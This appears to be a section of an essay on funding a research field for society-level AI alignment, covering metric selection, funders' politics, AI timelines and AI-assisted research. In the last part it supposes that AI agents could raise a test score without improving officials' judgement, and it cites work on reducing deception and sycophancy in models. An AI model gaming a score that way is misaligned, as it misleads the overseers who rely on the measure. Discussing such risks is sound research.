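Society-level alignment might not need a field of its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) surveys what could happen when AI agents make decisions in markets and organisations, and calls these questions "fundamentally economic". Economists already have journals, courses and experienced reviewers, and market design became a productive research area while remaining part of economics. Political scientists study influence over government, and sociologists study organisations.

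Edelman and Zhi-Xuan argue in *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI* that microeconomics, game theory, social choice, mechanism design and welfare economics are inadequate tools, because all five treat people as individuals with fixed preferences and leave out the shared values and norms that form those preferences. They want new versions of these theories that keep the formal guarantees, such as a proof that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

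The criticism may be right about shared values, but it doesn't rule out using the older theories for other questions. Moon and Boudreaux built their measures from social choice theory, and those measures need no information about where people's values come from. Calling for five established theories to be replaced also risks the kind of hostility that cryonics and nanotechnology met. Duvenaud took a similar risk when he told Wiblin that most economists were not taking full automation seriously and were not doing their job. But he also invited economists, sociologists and historians to improve on his amateur analysis.

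Work that takes up that invitation is worth funding. Jedlička argues that many gaps in the gradual scenarios arise because they cover too thinly the social domains they add to older accounts of AI risk. A field-builder could pay a labour economist, a scholar of public administration and a computer scientist to run the housing trial together. If existing departments then took over the work, the field-builder would have saved the cost of a new institution. The case for a separate field would be stronger if each discipline published only on its own part and nobody could review the whole.

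### Wrong targets and funders' politics

An early indicator can become a target before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who wants meaningful connection. A platform records this as daily active users, an advertiser as views, and investors as quarterly revenue. Each metric is useful to whoever adopts it, but none measures whether the person found meaningful connection.

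Single scores are especially risky. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 as shorthand, but cautions that the scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a city where everyone has moderate influence, or one where half the residents have a great deal and the rest have none.

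Field-builders can reduce this risk without waiting for a perfect measure. They can publish several indicators, keep the underlying records so that later researchers can recalculate them, and set a date when each indicator lapses unless reviewers renew it. The English death registers preserved what informants and doctors had reported, so later statisticians did not have to use William Farr's categories. Testers should also keep changing the inserted errors, since officials and suppliers could learn to spot a fixed set.

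Choosing an indicator also involves politics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people must first align the economy with wellbeing and environmental sustainability, and blames the pursuit of endless growth for much of the danger. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes making human flourishing a technical target alongside preventing harm. A funder who believes growth is the best route to flourishing would choose very different measures from one who agrees with the first paper.

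Muehlhauser's cases suggest that the worry about field-builders entrenching their own preferences is justified. He thinks neoliberalism may have succeeded mainly because its policies benefited businesses and wealthy people who could afford to promote it. Early money for bioethics gave one group of scholars a lasting influence over medical ethics, which many doctors resented. Field-builders who repeat the bioethicists' success could also write their own preferences into textbooks and laws before most people have heard of the subject.

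Astral Codex Ten argues that crowdsourced forecasts leave biased experts less room to influence an index, because anyone can see the questions and forecast the answers. This helps limit bias in the answers, but someone still chooses the questions. A better protection is to have people with opposed politics agree on an indicator before they see any results. For example, people who want generous benefits and people who want lower spending should both care whether officials catch wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. They are unlikely to agree in the same way on a measure of whether the economy serves human flourishing, so it is a poor first project.

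### Too little time

Current AI forecasts leave much less time than the older fields had. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

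Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

If Erdil's median is right, a field-builder has about 14 years. That is close to the 16 years between the first federal money for air pollution research and the court ruling that made impact statements matter, and to the time bioethics took to spread from a few centres to most medical schools. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may be able to do the research in only a year or so, when most of the six steps would barely have started.

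These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but institutions may take years to hand over decisions even when the technology is ready. The delay gives field-builders some extra time but also makes early measurements more valuable. Researchers, or an AI system, can develop a better theory in 2030, but no one can measure afterwards how well officials caught errors before AI drafted their decisions. If the shorter forecasts are right, the pilot dataset should therefore come first, even if its indicators are crude.

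Short forecasts also strengthen the case for measuring whether institutions could take decisions back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the necessary skills and knowledge. A welfare agency could switch off its AI system for a week each year and record how many claims its staff decided correctly. If the number fell every year, the agency would learn that it was losing this ability in time to hire and train people.

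### What AI researchers change

AI can already do some alignment research well when someone has defined the failure precisely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

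Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

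AI agents strengthen the case for starting with indicators. They could try thousands of ways to present a draft decision so that officials notice its errors, but only after someone has built a test that inserts errors into drafts and scores how well officials catch them. The agents could also find ways to raise the score without improving officials' judgement, such as highlighting every passage that resembles an inserted error, so people who know the agency's work would need to check promising methods on new kinds of error.

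AI may soon make writing model laws, reanalysing data and simulating institutions far cheaper than the table of first steps suggests. Persuading a ministry to open its records will still take months of meetings, and a legislature will still have to decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept. A funder with $2 million could therefore spend less on researchers' time and more on access to real decisions and on panels of experienced people who can tell which of many plausible AI-written studies deserve attention.
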